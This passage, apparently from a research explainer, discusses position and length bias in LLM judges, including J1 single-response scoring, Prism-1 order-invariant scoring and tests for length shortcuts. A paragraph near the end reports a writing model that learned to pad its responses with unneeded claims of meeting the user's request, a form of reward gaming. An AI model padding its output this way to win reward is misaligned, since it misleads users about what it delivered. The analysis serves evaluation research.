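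Sorting the two responses by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, hides the judge's position bias without removing it. The judge gives the same verdict however the dataset stores the pair, but the sorting rule determines which response the bias favors. When Teng and colleagues sorted options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's changed.

### Scoring each response alone

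Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores one response at a time, using the same pairs as the other versions. They split each pair into two prompts and gave a reward if the gold response scored higher. This version's verdict cannot depend on the order of the responses, but both responses can receive the same score.

| Judge and test set | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pairwise: mean accuracy | One at a time: right | One at a time: tied | One at a time: right, plus half of ties |
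|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 43.9% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 72.6% | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

The 8B pairwise judge here is the one with the consistency reward. Whitehouse and colleagues compare the first and third columns of percentages and conclude that scoring responses separately does better. On that measure, separate scoring is about 10 points ahead on PPE Correctness for the 8B model. But a pairwise judge gets no credit on that measure for pairs it judges correctly in only one order. If both kinds of undecided pair get half credit, the 8B versions are level on PPE Correctness and the 70B pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both tests.

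Separate scoring also takes less compute. The judge writes 300 to 400 tokens per response, compared with about 1,000 for a pair in both orders. Scoring ten responses to one prompt separately takes 10 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

Prism-1 applies the same idea within a single pass. The model reads the question once, then reads each option in a separate block that starts at the same position and can't see the other blocks. Each option's score is the model's log-odds of labeling it correct. Shuffling the options never changed its answers. Compared with an ordinary model given the same training, its accuracy was 0.9 points lower on Gemma and level on Qwen. When an answer counted only if it was right both before and after a shuffle, Prism-1 led by 1.6 points on Gemma and 3.7 on Qwen.

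Prism-1 needs fine-tuning before it is usable. It was about 4 points less accurate than the ordinary model on a task missing from its training data. It also can't answer questions that require a comparison, such as which option is the odd one out.

### Length and style survive a swap

A judge that always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent, and so is one that relies on any other feature of the responses themselves, such as headings, a confident tone or praise for the user.

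None of the methods above discourages this kind of shortcut. Suppose the gold response is longer in 60% of pairs. Swap augmentation does not change that figure, since both copies of a pair contain the same two texts. A judge that always picks the longer response chooses the same text in either order, so it incurs no disagreement penalty. It is right on 60% of pairs and receives 0.60 under J1's consistency reward, nearly as much as the content judge's 0.65. Removing position as a clue could even lead a judge to rely more on length.

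Jia and colleagues give an example of padding that position can't have caused. They trained one writing model with rewards from a reward model that scores each response alone, and another with their pairwise judge. The first model's responses averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of unnecessary explanation, such as claims that the text met the user's request. For the second model, the averages were 1,292 and 58. The comparison shows that a reward without any order effect can still encourage padding, but not that pairwise judging prevents it, because the two runs also used different training algorithms and different amounts of preference data.

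A researcher can check for a length shortcut by comparing accuracy on pairs whose gold response is longer with accuracy on pairs whose gold response is shorter. A large gap suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because the two groups contain different pairs. Length has no equivalent of the swap test, since changing a response's length means rewriting it, which may also change its quality.
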